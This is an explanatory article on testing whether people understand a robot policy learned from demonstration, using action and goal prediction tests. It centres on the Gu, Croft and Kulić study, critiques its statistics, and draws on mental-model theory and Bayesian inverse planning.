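# Testing whether people understand a learned robot policy: predicting its next action and predicting its goal

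## What is a person asked to predict, and why is that a test of understanding?

People who teach a robot or work near one need some idea of what it will do. Researchers in human-robot interaction test that idea by asking for predictions. Suppose a robot moves on a grid where two cells are possible destinations, and a person has taught it by steering it to those cells a few times. The person then sees the robot on a random cell and predicts its next move. For a second question, the robot starts on another random cell, and the person predicts whether it will end up at the first destination, the second, or neither if it moves by itself. After each answer, the person rates their certainty from 1 to 7.

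Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, put these questions to people who were teaching such a robot. They used the question about the next move, an action prediction test, to measure low-level understanding of the robot's behaviour. They used the question about the destination, a goal prediction test, to measure high-level understanding.

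### What the robot has learned

Three terms from machine learning describe what the person is trying to predict. A *state* is the situation the robot is in, which here is the cell it occupies. An *action* is something it can do in that state, such as step left. A *policy* π is the rule that gives the robot's action π(s) in each state s.

On a grid, the policy amounts to an arrow on every cell. In the action prediction test, the person predicts which way one arrow points. For the destination question, the person has to follow the arrows from a given cell to predict which of two destinations the robot will reach. They can also answer "neither", because the arrows may not lead to a destination. If each cell has one fixed arrow and nothing knocks the robot off course, a robot that reaches neither destination will eventually return to a cell it has already visited and repeat the same path from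 there.

A programmer could set the arrows by hand, whereas a learning algorithm usually sets them using a *reward function*, a numerical score for states or actions that the policy should maximise over time. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that receives a large reward for picking up dirt and a large penalty for falling down stairs. If the robot starts near the stairs, this trade-off may lead it to take a cautious route to the dirt. Someone who knew only about the reward for dirt would not predict the detour.

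In *learning from demonstration*, a person shows the robot examples of the task and the robot generalises from them. Some methods train the policy directly on pairs of observations and actions, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes for a robot that learns to move a book. Others use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a reward function that would account for the observed behaviour, and a planning calculation then finds the best action in every state under that reward. The grid robot of Gu and colleagues learned this way, so there were two calculations between the paths the teacher showed and the arrows the teacher later had to predict.

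### Why the policy can surprise its own teacher

A handful of demonstrations may cover only a small part of the grid, yet the policy has an arrow for every cell. This generalisation makes the method attractive, since nobody wants to show a robot every case, but it can also go wrong. *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (2019) lists undemonstrated states and ambiguous demonstrations among the results of poor teaching that can make a robot perform badly.

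*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a simple case of a state that was never demonstrated. The demonstrator starts at the root of a branching path and always walks to the best end point, on the far right. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where it can reach only two end points, neither of which appeared in any demonstration. Nothing in the demonstrations favours either end point, so the person who gave them has no basis for predicting which one the learner will reach.

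Ambiguity can arise even in cells that the teacher did visit. The teachers in the grid task had in mind an instruction to go to the preferred destination if a budget of moves allowed it, and otherwise to go to the other one. The algorithm received their paths but not the instruction. Each of the teacher's moves also had a 20% chance of sending the robot sideways, so a path could include steps the teacher never chose. A demonstration that looks to the teacher like an obvious instance of the rule may fit several other rules just as well. Once the robot moves by itself, an error can take it into situations that the demonstrations barely cover, a problem that *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* points out for learned policies generally.

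Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025) argue in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* that people tend to project their own experience onto a machine that learns quite differently. In their puzzle game, one teacher wanted to convey "different shapes and colors" and showed the robot a blue circle, a red circle and a yellow square. These examples had three colours but only two shapes, and the robot learned that colours should differ but nothing about shapes.

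Watching the robot does not necessarily correct this. *Grounding Insight* (2026) examined a dataset that includes 816 statements from people who had observed reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The observers seemed to equate visible success with learning. One concluded that the robot had gained knowledge over three attempts and lost that knowledge when it made another error.

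### Mental models

The teacher ends up with a *mental model* of the robot, an internal representation that a person uses to explain and predict what a system does. The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that the mind builds small-scale models of reality. According to *Reasoning about possibilities*, he thought that people run these models faster than real time, so that their predictions can guide their decisions. Philip Johnson-Laird turned the idea into a theory of reasoning in his 1983 book *Mental Models*. An introduction to that theory, *What are mental models?*, describes the models as simulations of the world that the mind constructs when people think and reason.

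Johnson-Laird required a model's structure to correspond as far as possible to the structure of the situation, while Craik required only that the model have the same inputs and outputs as the thing it represents. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine with a crank and geared shafts that forecasts tides but has no structural resemblance to the earth, the moon or the sea. A prediction test checks whether a person's model of the robot meets Craik's requirement. It gives much weaker evidence about the model's structure, because a person could get the arrows right by a method unrelated to how the robot computes them.

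Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, applied the concept of mental models to everyday devices such as calculators and text editors. He distinguished the system itself, an accurate description of the system, the user's mental model of it, and the researcher's conception of that mental model. With the grid robot, researchers have unusually good access to the first two because they can look up the arrow for any cell, but they have to infer the user's mental model from what the user says and does.

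Norman also required a mental model to have predictive power, so that people could "run" it in their heads. This is the reason for testing understanding by prediction. Someone with a good model of the grid robot should be able to imagine how it would move from an unfamiliar cell. Narayan models the human learner as performing inverse reinforcement learning. The learner watches demonstrations, estimates how heavily the robot's reward function weights each feature of the environment, and then plans with those weights to predict the robot's path in a new grid. This assumption does not fit everyone. Narayan sorted participants into several learning styles and found that those who reasoned in roughly this way predicted best.

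A wrong prediction is hard to interpret. According to Norman, mental models are incomplete, people forget parts of them, and people's ability to run them is severely limited. A teacher who misjudges the robot's destination may misunderstand the policy, or may understand it but lose track of the arrows after the sixth step.

Norman also observed that people's mental models include a sense of how certain each part is. The calculator users he watched pressed the clear key several times before a new problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, because they doubted their own grasp of what the key did. They could still solve the problems, so their answers alone would not have revealed this doubt. The 1 to 7 certainty ratings are an attempt to record it.

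### Forward simulation and its place among other measures

Explainable AI research tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this general kind of test *forward simulation*. A person receives an explanation and an input and must simulate the model's output, "regardless of the true output". Doshi-Velez and Kim class this as human-grounded evaluation, in which real people do a simplified task. Such experiments cost less than a trial in the real application and, unlike a purely mathematical measure of interpretability, still involve people.

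A person is asked to predict the policy's true output, even when the task clearly calls for something else. If the learned policy drives the grid robot into a corner, "into the corner" is the correct answer. People who answer with what the robot should do will score well only where the robot does its job. A robot that had learned the task perfectly would therefore make a poor test, because anyone who knew the task could predict where it was going.

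In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, each question comes with an explanation. The robot version is looser, since the explanation may be an *explanatory trajectory*, a run of the learned policy that the person watches before the test, or there may be no explanation beyond the experience of teaching the robot. Forward simulation also takes many forms outside robotics, and *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) argues that researchers need a consensus on how to do it.

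Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, treat prediction as part of a broader scheme. They hypothesize that good, satisfying explanations help users form a good mental model, which in turn leads to better performance and appropriate trust. Each of these steps could fail, so each needs its own measure. Independent researchers can judge beforehand whether an explanation is clear and precise. The remaining measures concern the user, and the right-hand column below applies them to the grid robot.

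| Measure | What it records | A version for the grid robot |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How far users feel that they understand the system | Agreement with "I understand what the robot learnt" |
| Mental model | What users believe about the system's workings | Predictions of moves and destinations |
| Curiosity | What prompts users to seek an explanation | Surprise at a move, or a wish to know the next one |
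| Trust | Whether users trust the system and would rely on it | Willingness to let the robot run unattended |
| Task performance | How well the user and the system do the work | Quality of the robot's behaviour after more teaching |

Hoffman and colleagues list prediction among the methods for drawing out a user's mental model, and they also count correct predictions as one aspect of the user's performance. They call prediction a "quick window" into mental models, but want researchers to add a confidence rating and a free response in which the user justifies the prediction. The grid test includes the rating but not the justification. Hoffman and colleagues also advise researchers to use more than one method, because the results may disagree. In one experiment they cite, people who drew adequate diagrams of a system were no better at predicting it.

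### What "low level" and "high level" mean

A low-level prediction is about the robot's action in one state, while a high-level prediction is about the outcome of a whole run or the aim behind it. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, put the next action and the overall goal at opposite ends of a time scale, with sub-goals in between. In their example, a soldier in a small game world guards farmers against skeletons. The soldier's next action is a step north, and its goal is to protect the villager.

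The goal question has two forms. In *end-state prediction*, which the grid test uses, the person says where the robot will finish from a given start. In *goal identification*, which Gyevnar and Towers propose, the person picks the agent's objective from a list of candidates.

These levels are different from the local and global understanding that Doshi-Velez and Kim discuss. They use "local" for knowing the reasons for a specific decision and "global" for knowing what patterns hold in general. Both questions about the grid robot start from a single cell, and neither requires the person to give a reason. A researcher who wants to claim that someone understands the policy in general has to argue from many such answers, and the strength of the claim depends on how well the cells were chosen.

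### Predicting the robot and claiming to understand it

A much easier method is to ask people whether they understand. Gu and colleagues also did this, and the satisfaction item in the table comes from their survey. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, distinguish what the two methods measure. *Objective understanding* is actual comprehension, which researchers usually measure as the accuracy of a person's mental model on a task such as forward simulation. *Subjective understanding* is the level of understanding people say they have, usually in a questionnaire. Some researchers have used self-ratings in place of accuracy, which is risky because the two can differ, as they did among nursing staff whom Gebellí and colleagues followed through five weeks with a patrolling robot.

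Gyevnar and Towers argue for objective measures because self-reports capture users' opinions and may vary with the wording of a question or the make-up of the sample. They still consider self-reports useful for finding out what people prefer. Their argument seems right for any claim about what people know of a policy, though "objective" is a slight overstatement. The policy determines which answer is correct, but the researcher still chooses which cells to ask about and which answers to offer.

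A certainty rating is also a self-report, but it applies to one answer, which the researcher can mark right or wrong. A teacher who rates their certainty in a prediction at 7 and gets it wrong holds a confident false belief about the robot. The survey item would not reveal that belief, and the accuracy score would not distinguish it from a wrong guess.

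## How was the paired test run, and what did it find?

Gu and colleagues asked 26 staff and students at Monash University in Australia to make both kinds of prediction and rate their certainty in each. Earlier experiments on explanations for robots that learn from demonstration had measured how well the robot learned. As far as Gu and colleagues knew, theirs was the first to measure whether explanations also improved the teacher's understanding.

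After every set of demonstrations, half of the participants watched explanatory trajectories, which were runs of the policy their own robot had just learned. The other half taught without seeing their robots move by themselves. The procedure was otherwise the same for both groups.

The participants knew more about robots than the novices Gu and colleagues designed the method for. On a scale from 1 to 7, 85% rated their experience with robotics at 4 or higher, and 76% did so for machine learning. People who already know what a policy is may find it easier to imagine one, so novices might have scored lower.

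The robot appeared only on a laptop screen. Each session lasted 20 to 30 minutes and began with a video and a practice round. In the practice round, participants saw explanatory trajectories from a policy the researchers had prepared, and they knew these did not come from their own teaching. So even the no-feedback group had some idea of what a robot's run looked like before the main task.

### How the robot learned

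Participants had to teach the robot to reach a goal from any cell on the grid. They gave demonstrations in sets of five and chose the starting cell for each demonstration. Under the move-budget rule, they headed for the non-preferred goal only when the preferred one was out of reach. A demonstration counted only if it reached one of the two goals.

After each set, the computer estimated a reward function from the demonstrations. It used *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. This method treats the demonstrator as someone who usually, but not always, takes paths with a high total reward. In its simplest form, the probability of a path τ grows exponentially with the sum of the rewards r(s) of the states on it:

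P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ r(s))

The algorithm adjusts the rewards until paths drawn from this formula visit each cell about as often as the demonstrations do. Many probability distributions over paths could match those visit frequencies. "Maximum entropy" means the method picks the one that requires the fewest assumptions beyond matching them.

Gu and colleagues gave every cell its own separate reward, with no shared features such as distance from a wall. What the algorithm learned about one cell therefore did not automatically carry over to its neighbour. To find a route from cells that no demonstration had touched, the robot relied on a second calculation, *value iteration*. This gives each cell a value V(s), which combines the reward there with the value of where the robot can go next:

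V(s) = r(s) + γ maxₐ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next cell after action a, E is the average over possible outcomes, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The computer applies the formula repeatedly until the values settle. The arrow on each cell then points in the direction with the highest expected value.

Gu and colleagues set γ to 0.9, so a reward ten moves away counts for about 35% of its full value. A modest reward nearby can therefore outweigh a larger one at a distant goal. This is one way a robot could end up circling among a few cells without reaching the goal.

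After each set, the participants saw the *robot performance*, which was the percentage of cells from which the policy would reach a goal they had demonstrated if nothing pushed the robot sideways. The participants completed the task when performance exceeded 95% or they had given ten sets, and could then stop or carry on.

The performance figure did not account for the move budget, so a robot that always headed for the preferred goal, however far away, could score 100% without having learned its teacher's rule. In the tests, someone who predicted that such a robot would follow the rule would sometimes be wrong.

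### What the feedback group watched

A computer selected the explanatory trajectories automatically. It ran the learned policy from starting cells across the grid, without sideways slips, and sorted the runs into successes and failures. It then chose five runs in roughly the same proportion, rounding the number of failures up. If the robot succeeded from 70% of the starts, for example, two of the five runs would be failures. At 98%, one would still be a failure, so all five would be successes only if the robot succeeded from every start.

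Gu and colleagues wanted viewers to see what the robot could and could not do. They drew on *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, which found that people taught better when they saw runs that showed how far the policy had generalised. Seeing runs from places they had already taught, or had chosen to look at, made no significant difference. That study used hand-designed explanations, which become impractical to produce as the number of possible states grows.

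The no-feedback group also watched explanatory trajectories, but only after its last predictions, so the trajectories could not affect its teaching or test scores.

### The questions and the score from guessing

Everyone took both tests twice, once after the first set of demonstrations and once after the last. Each time, they predicted the next action in five random cells and the destination from five random starting cells, assuming the robot would not slip. For the destination, they could answer the preferred goal, the non-preferred goal or no goal.

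The computer timed each test from when its window opened until it closed, so the times include the certainty ratings as well as the predictions. Gu and colleagues added the times for the first and last tests together.

With three answers to choose from, someone guessing at random would get 1.67 out of five destinations right on average. The chance level for actions is less certain, because Gu and colleagues do not list the moves participants could choose from. During demonstrations, the robot sometimes slipped perpendicular to the chosen direction, which suggests the options were up, down, left and right. Guessing among those four moves would give an average of 1.25 correct answers, or 1.00 if staying still was also an option.

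### The scores

Both groups improved on both tests. The table gives the mean number of correct predictions out of five, as the 2024 preprint reports them.

| Prediction | Group | First test | Last test | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Next action | No feedback | 1.54 | 3.31 | +1.77 |
| Next action | Feedback | 2.31 | 4.00 | +1.69 |
| Destination | No feedback | 1.90 | 3.90 | +2.00 |
| Destination | Feedback | 3.30 | 4.80 | +1.50 |

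All four improvements were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.008. Gu and colleagues also report that the feedback group was significantly more accurate than the no-feedback group in every comparison, on the first test as well as the last.

The action scores are consistent with two groups of 13 people. Gu and colleagues excluded six participants from the destination scores after a data-processing error, and the mean destination scores are consistent with two groups of ten. The researchers considered the remaining data valid because the participants had not been aware of the error.

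On the first test, the no-feedback group did little better than guessing. They correctly predicted 20 of 65 actions, where random choices among four moves would get about 16, and 19 of 50 destinations, where guessing would get about 17. They had just taught the robot five times and knew exactly what they had shown it, but this gave them very little idea of what it would do.

The feedback group already had an advantage at this stage, correctly predicting 30 of 65 actions and 33 of 50 destinations. The tasks are listed in the order demonstration, explanation and prediction, so this group had apparently watched its first five explanatory trajectories before answering. One participant said, "I know exactly what it was doing from the first feedback". Another said the first runs had caught them off guard.

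The advantage did not grow with further feedback. The gap between the groups in predicting actions was 0.77 on the first test and 0.69 on the last. The gap in predicting destinations fell from 1.40 to 0.90, though the feedback group had little room left to improve. This pattern fits Gu and colleagues' suggestion that explanations may matter most at the beginning, when people have the most misconceptions to correct. The later explanatory trajectories may still have helped people keep up with a policy that changed after every set.

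By the end, the feedback group had almost reached the maximum score for destinations. The reported mean of 4.80 and standard deviation of 0.40 imply that eight of the ten people got all five destinations right and two got four. When most people get full marks, the test cannot show whether some of them understand the robot better than others.

The group's last action scores are stranger. A mean of 4.00 and a standard deviation of 0.39 imply that eleven of the 13 people got exactly four right, one got three and one got five. If each answer had an independent 80% chance of being correct, we would expect only about five people to score exactly four. Gu and colleagues do not comment on this, and nothing in the design obviously explains why almost everyone missed exactly one.

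### Certainty, speed and opinions

Gu and colleagues expected explanatory trajectories to make people more certain as well as more accurate. They compared the two groups' certainty on the first and last versions of both tests. The only significant difference among the four comparisons was on the last destination test, where the feedback group was more certain and 96% of its predictions were correct.

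Certainty about actions did not differ significantly between the groups, or between the first and last tests. The no-feedback group more than doubled its action score without becoming noticeably more certain. Group averages cannot show whether people were well calibrated, meaning more certain about the answers they got right.

Gu and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between actions and destinations. In many cells, several moves may be about equally good, so a person could know where the robot was going and still doubt its next step. The robot's overall behaviour may also change less than its individual moves from one set of demonstrations to the next, so people who watched many explanatory trajectories could become sure of the destinations while the arrows kept changing.

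Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment tested neither. The single positive result could be due to chance. Even if feedback had no effect on certainty, four independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one significant difference about 19% of the time.

The feedback group was significantly faster at predicting destinations. It was also faster on average at predicting actions, but this difference narrowly missed significance. Gu and colleagues suggest that explanatory trajectories may reduce the mental effort of prediction, since the group was quicker and more accurate. The result of the last destination test may have a simpler explanation, since people who knew that their robot always reached a goal had only two answers to consider.

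After the task, participants rated their satisfaction with the robot, their understanding of what it had learned, their own teaching and how mentally demanding the task was. None of these ratings differed significantly between the groups. People who watched their robot after every set predicted it better than people who saw theirs move only after the last test, but they did not report understanding it better.

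Gu and colleagues attribute this partly to the design, in which each person experienced only one condition and had nothing to compare it with. People in the no-feedback group could not easily tell what the missing explanations would have added. One participant in that group said it was hard to describe how their understanding had changed because they saw explanations only at the end. Most robots in both groups also eventually worked well, which may have led to similar ratings of satisfaction and teaching.

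Having every participant try every condition would deal with the problem of comparison. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), which cites the study, describes such an experiment with a real robot arm. Before giving a corrective demonstration, each participant received no guidance in one condition, watched the robot carry out its current policy in another, and received an explanation based on features of the task in a third. The researchers wanted to know which kind of feedback led to more informative demonstrations. The design also separates the effect of watching the robot from the effect of another kind of explanation, which Gu and colleagues could not do with only one kind of feedback.

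### Each person predicted a different robot

The participants all answered questions about the robots they had taught. This makes sense if the aim is to find out whether teachers understand their own robots, but it makes the groups harder to compare because some policies are easier to predict than others.

Every robot in the feedback group eventually reached 100% performance. In the no-feedback group, six people were still teaching when they reached the limit of ten sets, and four of them never got their robots to 100%. The feedback group also needed fewer demonstrations. Its better teaching changed the test, whether or not that teaching came from the group's better understanding.

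Once a robot reaches a goal from every cell, "no goal" is never the right answer, and participants could work this out from the performance figure on their screens. Someone who ruled out "no goal" and guessed between the two destinations would average 2.50 right out of five, rather than the 1.67 expected from guessing among all three answers. The feedback group's 4.80 is far above 2.50. The no-feedback group's 3.90 is above it too, and many people in that group could also have ruled out "no goal" because their robots performed well by the end.

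Even 2.50 may be too low. Gu and colleagues do not report how often each answer was correct. If a robot went to the preferred goal from 80% of the cells, a person who always answered "preferred goal" would get four out of five right on average. In the extreme case where a teacher demonstrated only one goal, a robot at 100% performance would go to that goal from everywhere, and every question would have the same correct answer. This case may be realistic, since one participant in the no-feedback group said they realised only after some time that they could use the non-preferred goal.

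The performance figure could also help people on the first test. A person who saw that the robot succeeded from only 30% of cells could answer "no goal" every time and expect to get 3.50 right without knowing any particular route. The no-feedback group scored 1.90, so most of its members probably did not use the figure this way, or their robots succeeded from more than 30% of cells.

Changes in the robots also make it unclear why people's predictions improved from the first test to the last. People who expect the robot to do its job will predict it better as it improves, even if they have learned nothing about how this particular robot behaves.

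This could account for much of the no-feedback group's improvement, since its members never saw their robots move before the last test. They may also have learned something from teaching. One said their predictions improved because they could remember how they had trained the robot. The scores cannot show how much each contributed.

The first test gives a fairer comparison between the groups. Everyone had given five demonstrations without first seeing how their own robot behaved, so the explanatory trajectories could not yet have improved the teaching. Apart from chance differences between small groups, there is no reason to expect that the feedback group's robots were easier to predict at that point. The feedback group's early lead is therefore the study's best evidence that watching the robot helps people predict it, even though the scores at the end were more impressive.

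The evidence is still limited. A rough recalculation from the reported means and standard deviations, using a two-sided Welch t-test, gives p-values between about 0.04 and 0.10 for the four differences in accuracy between the groups. Gu and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks and is better suited to scores from zero to five, but the recalculation does suggest that the differences are close to the usual significance threshold. Gu and colleagues also ran more than 20 significance tests and do not mention correcting for this. The improvements from the first test to the last have much smaller p-values and would remain significant after a correction across those four comparisons, but changes in the robots could explain these improvements more easily than the other results.

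### Why the explanations may suit one test better

An explanatory trajectory shows which goal the robot reaches, if any, which is what people have to predict in the goal prediction test. It also shows the outcome of starting from any other cell on the path. If the robot passes through twelve cells on its way to the preferred goal, it would reach that goal from any of them, because its policy always gives the same action in the same cell and there are no slips.

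The run also shows the correct action in each of those cells, so it contains the answers to both tests. The destinations are probably easier to remember, because a viewer can reduce the run to "from this side, it goes to the preferred goal" and apply that to nearby cells. To predict the actions, the viewer has to remember or reconstruct each turn. Gu and colleagues do not say whether the random test cells could lie on paths the participant had just watched. If they could, some correct answers may have come from memory of a particular run.

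After accounting for guessing, the scores are consistent with this advantage for destinations. If chance on the last test is 2.50 for destinations and 1.25 for actions, the no-feedback group scored about 55% of the way from chance to a perfect score on both destinations and actions. The feedback group scored 92% of the way for destinations and 73% for actions. With such small groups and six people missing from one of the tests, the difference could easily be accidental.

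### "Understanding" and "ability to predict"

The abstract's description of the result changed between versions. Gu and colleagues posted the preprint on 8 October 2024 and revised it two days later. In its abstract, they wrote that their feedback system could improve "user understanding of the robot". In the version published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* in July 2025, they instead referred to "the user's ability to predict the robot's goals and actions".

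The later wording is closer to what the researchers measured. The participants did not have to justify their predictions. Responses to the one survey question directly about understanding showed no significant difference.

Even the narrower claim depends on whose robot a person has to predict. In the final test, the feedback group may have been better at predicting robots in general, known its own robots better, or had robots that were easier to predict. Researchers could separate these possibilities by asking both groups about the same fixed policies, including some that fail. They could pair each person in the no-feedback group with someone in the feedback group and ask both people about both robots. Gu and colleagues recommend that further studies remove potential confounds and find ways to make the robot's individual moves less ambiguous. They planned to extend their work to a more complex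 robot and task.

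## Why can a person pass one test and fail the other?

In the last tests of the paired study, people who had watched their robots predicted 80% of the moves and 96% of the destinations correctly. This gap is odd because a route is made of moves, so a mistake about any of them could put the imagined robot on the wrong path. The gap is easier to explain by looking at what each question requires people to know and how they answer it.

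### Where the robot stops and what its training rewarded

The goal question can ask where the robot will finish or what objective it was trained on, and these can have different correct answers. A researcher can check an end-state prediction by running the policy. For a goal identification test, Gyevnar and Towers propose writing several reward functions that do not overlap, training a separate agent on each, and describing each objective in plain language. For the soldier in their game world, the options include protecting the villager, only killing skeletons, and dying as soon as possible.

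An agent can end up somewhere that its training never rewarded. Suppose a programmer rewards a grid robot only for reaching a blue goal, but stops the training too early, and the robot circles in a corner. The correct answer for its end state is then "neither goal", even though the correct answer for its objective is "reach the blue goal". Someone who has read the programmer's notes but never seen the robot move would probably identify the objective and get the end state wrong. Someone who has watched it circle might get the end state right and the objective wrong.

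Agents with different objectives can also finish in the same place. A soldier trained to protect the villager and one trained only to kill skeletons may both end up next to the same dead skeleton. An observer who knew only where each soldier stopped could not tell which objective it had.

Gu and colleagues used end-state prediction. Goal identification would have been awkward because their robots inferred a separate reward for every cell. The correct answer would have been a grid of numbers, which might not match the rule the teacher was trying to convey.

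### From moves to destinations

If nothing pushes the robot off course, its policy determines where it ends up from every cell. A person who knew every arrow and could follow them without losing track would get every destination right. But a person who knew every destination could still get arrows wrong, because many different sets of arrows lead to the same destinations.

A robot moves on a four-by-four grid with a goal in the top right corner. From nine of the other 15 cells, moving up and moving right both bring it closer to the goal. A policy can use either move in each of these cells, so 2⁹ = 512 policies take a shortest route to the goal from every cell. A person who knows only that the robot takes a shortest route to the goal can predict where it will end up from any cell. They can work out its next move in the six cells along the top and right edges, but have to guess between two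 moves in the other nine, so on average they would get 70% of the moves right.

A person can also predict most moves correctly but get most destinations wrong. For example, a corridor might have ten cells and a goal just beyond the tenth, with every arrow pointing towards the goal except the one in the eighth cell, which points back. A robot that starts in any of the first eight cells ends up moving back and forth between the seventh and the eighth. Someone who believes that all the arrows point towards the goal will predict the right move in nine of the ten cells, but the right destination from only two, the ninth and the tenth.

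A person who knows the reward function and how the robot's moves work can in principle calculate the best policy. They may still be unable to predict the robot's next move when several are equally good, and they will get some moves wrong if training fell short of the best policy. Inferring the reward function from the policy is also uncertain, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour.

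These examples show that the two scores can differ, but not why they differed as they did in the paired study. Suppose a route has ten steps and a person has an 80% chance of predicting each one correctly, independently of the others. The chance of getting all ten right is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%. To get 96% of such routes entirely right, the person would need to be right about each step 99.6% of the time.

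The steps are unlikely to be independent, since a person who misunderstands one part of the grid may get several neighbouring cells wrong. That would concentrate the mistakes on fewer routes and raise the 11%. Gu and colleagues used random cells for both tests, so predicting the first step of a run in the destination test is the same kind of task as predicting an action in the action test. But if people could get a destination right only by getting every step right, they should get no more destinations right than first steps, or about 80%.

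The feedback group's 96% is well above that. With so few people, chance could account for part of the gap, but the gap suggests that people sometimes predicted the destination correctly without getting every step right.

One reason a person can mispredict the robot's next action but still predict its goal is that different routes can lead to the same goal. If a person imagines the robot stepping up where it actually steps right, the imagined robot lands in a nearby cell, and the arrows there may well lead to the same goal. The mistake changes the predicted goal only if it takes the imagined robot into a region with a different outcome. On a grid with two goals, most cells may be far from a boundary between such regions.

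People may also not imagine the steps at all. Two participants in the feedback group described their robots by side of the grid. One said the robot looked "like it was having trouble from the other side", and the other said "it's not going to learn from one side". Such a summary can fail completely when the robot departs from the pattern, as it does for someone who assumes that everything in the corridor moves towards the goal.

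### Working backwards from a move to a goal

So far, the person has used knowledge of the policy to predict where the robot will go. An observer who does not know the robot's goal can also reason in the opposite direction, from what the robot does to what it is heading for. *Bayes' rule* describes how to do this:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) P(goal)

P(goal) is how likely the observer thought the goal was before seeing the action. P(action | goal) is how likely the robot would be to take that action if it had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer multiplies the two numbers for each possible goal and scales the results to add up to 1.

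Suppose a robot is equally likely to be heading for a green goal or a blue one. It steps east with probability 0.5 if the goal is green and 0.9 if it is blue. After one step east, multiplying the probability of that step by the initial probability of each goal gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for green and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for blue. The probability of blue is then 0.45 / 0.70, or 64%. After three steps east with the same probabilities each time, comparing 0.5³ with 0.9³ gives a probability of 85% for blue.

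The starting probabilities matter too. An observer who initially gave blue only a 20% chance would put it at 59% after the same three steps.

The observer can then use the inferred goal to predict the next move, by working out the chance of a step east under each goal and weighting it by how likely that goal now seems.

| Steps east seen so far | Probability that the goal is blue | Probability that the next step is east |
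|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 64% | 76% |
| 2 | 76% | 81% |
| 3 | 85% | 84% |

Before the robot moves, the observer has no idea which goal it is heading for but can predict a step east with 70% confidence. Learning the goal would not necessarily improve the prediction of the next move. If someone told the observer that the goal was green, the chance of a step east would fall to 50%, and the observer's best guess about the next move would be right only half the time.

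The values of P(action | goal) have to come from somewhere. A common formula favours actions that make the journey cheap, much like the one for the teachers' paths in the paired study:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

Here, the cost is what remains to reach the goal after taking the action, and β describes how consistently the agent takes the lowest-cost option. At β = 0, it chooses at random. Suppose the robot can only step east, which takes it one step closer to the blue goal, or west, which takes it one step further away. The remaining distances then differ by two steps. With β at about 1.1, the formula gives the step east a probability of 0.9. If east and west were equally good ways to reach the green goal, each would have a probability of 0.5.

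*Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) uses this kind of formula and multiplies the probabilities over successive actions, as in the three-step example. It also infers what the agent believes about its surroundings, because an agent mistaken about where things are may take a strange route to an ordinary goal.

Assuming that a learned robot policy is reasonably efficient can be a problem. An observer who considers only the green and blue goals will divide all the probability between them, even if the robot is about to get stuck. The observer could add "neither" to the list, but would then need some idea of how a robot that reaches neither goal tends to move, and such a robot might look as if it is heading for one of them until the last few cells.

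### How closely people follow this calculation

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested whether people's judgements fit this account. "Inverse planning" means running a planning calculation backwards, from actions to the goal that would explain them. In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of agents, introduced as intelligent aliens, moving through simple mazes with goals marked A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was.

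Some mazes had a solid wall, and others had a wall with a gap that offered a shortcut to B. If an agent went around the wall instead of through the gap, people thought B was less likely to be its goal than if it took the same path around a solid wall. When such an agent later turned towards B, people quickly changed their minds.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and rated which goal the agent was pursuing at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched between one and four example paths and predicted which of two routes the same agent would take from a new starting point. One route went directly to the goal, while the other detoured through a place where the agent might have been stopping on purpose.

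Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with four models, three based on inverse planning and one that considered only the agent's latest move. The table shows the correlation between each model and people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| What the model assumes about the agent | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| It keeps one goal throughout | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
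| It may change its goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| It may have a stop to make on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Its goal is whatever it last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The future-route experiment comes closest to testing action prediction, and people's answers depended on what they thought the agent's goal was. They expected the indirect route when the agent had made a large detour, especially if it had passed through the same place from several starting points. A small detour that an obstacle could explain did not have this effect. Someone who recognised the final goal but not the stop along the way would have predicted the wrong route.

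The last-move rule, which considers only the agent's latest step, matched people's judgements of the current goal almost as well as the best model did. In most of those trials, using only the latest step would have produced much the same ratings as using the whole path, so Baker and colleagues examined the trials where the ratings should differ. At one point, the agent's latest moves fitted A and B equally well, but it had earlier gone around a wall instead of through the gap that led to B. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, so they were using the earlier part of the path.

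The experiments are good evidence that people's judgements, on average, resemble inverse planning in simple mazes. They do not establish that each person carries out such a calculation, or show how often people would be right about a learned policy. The researchers drew the paths themselves and told people that the aliens were intelligent, so the correlations measure how well a model matches the observers' judgements, not how well the observers understand a robot.

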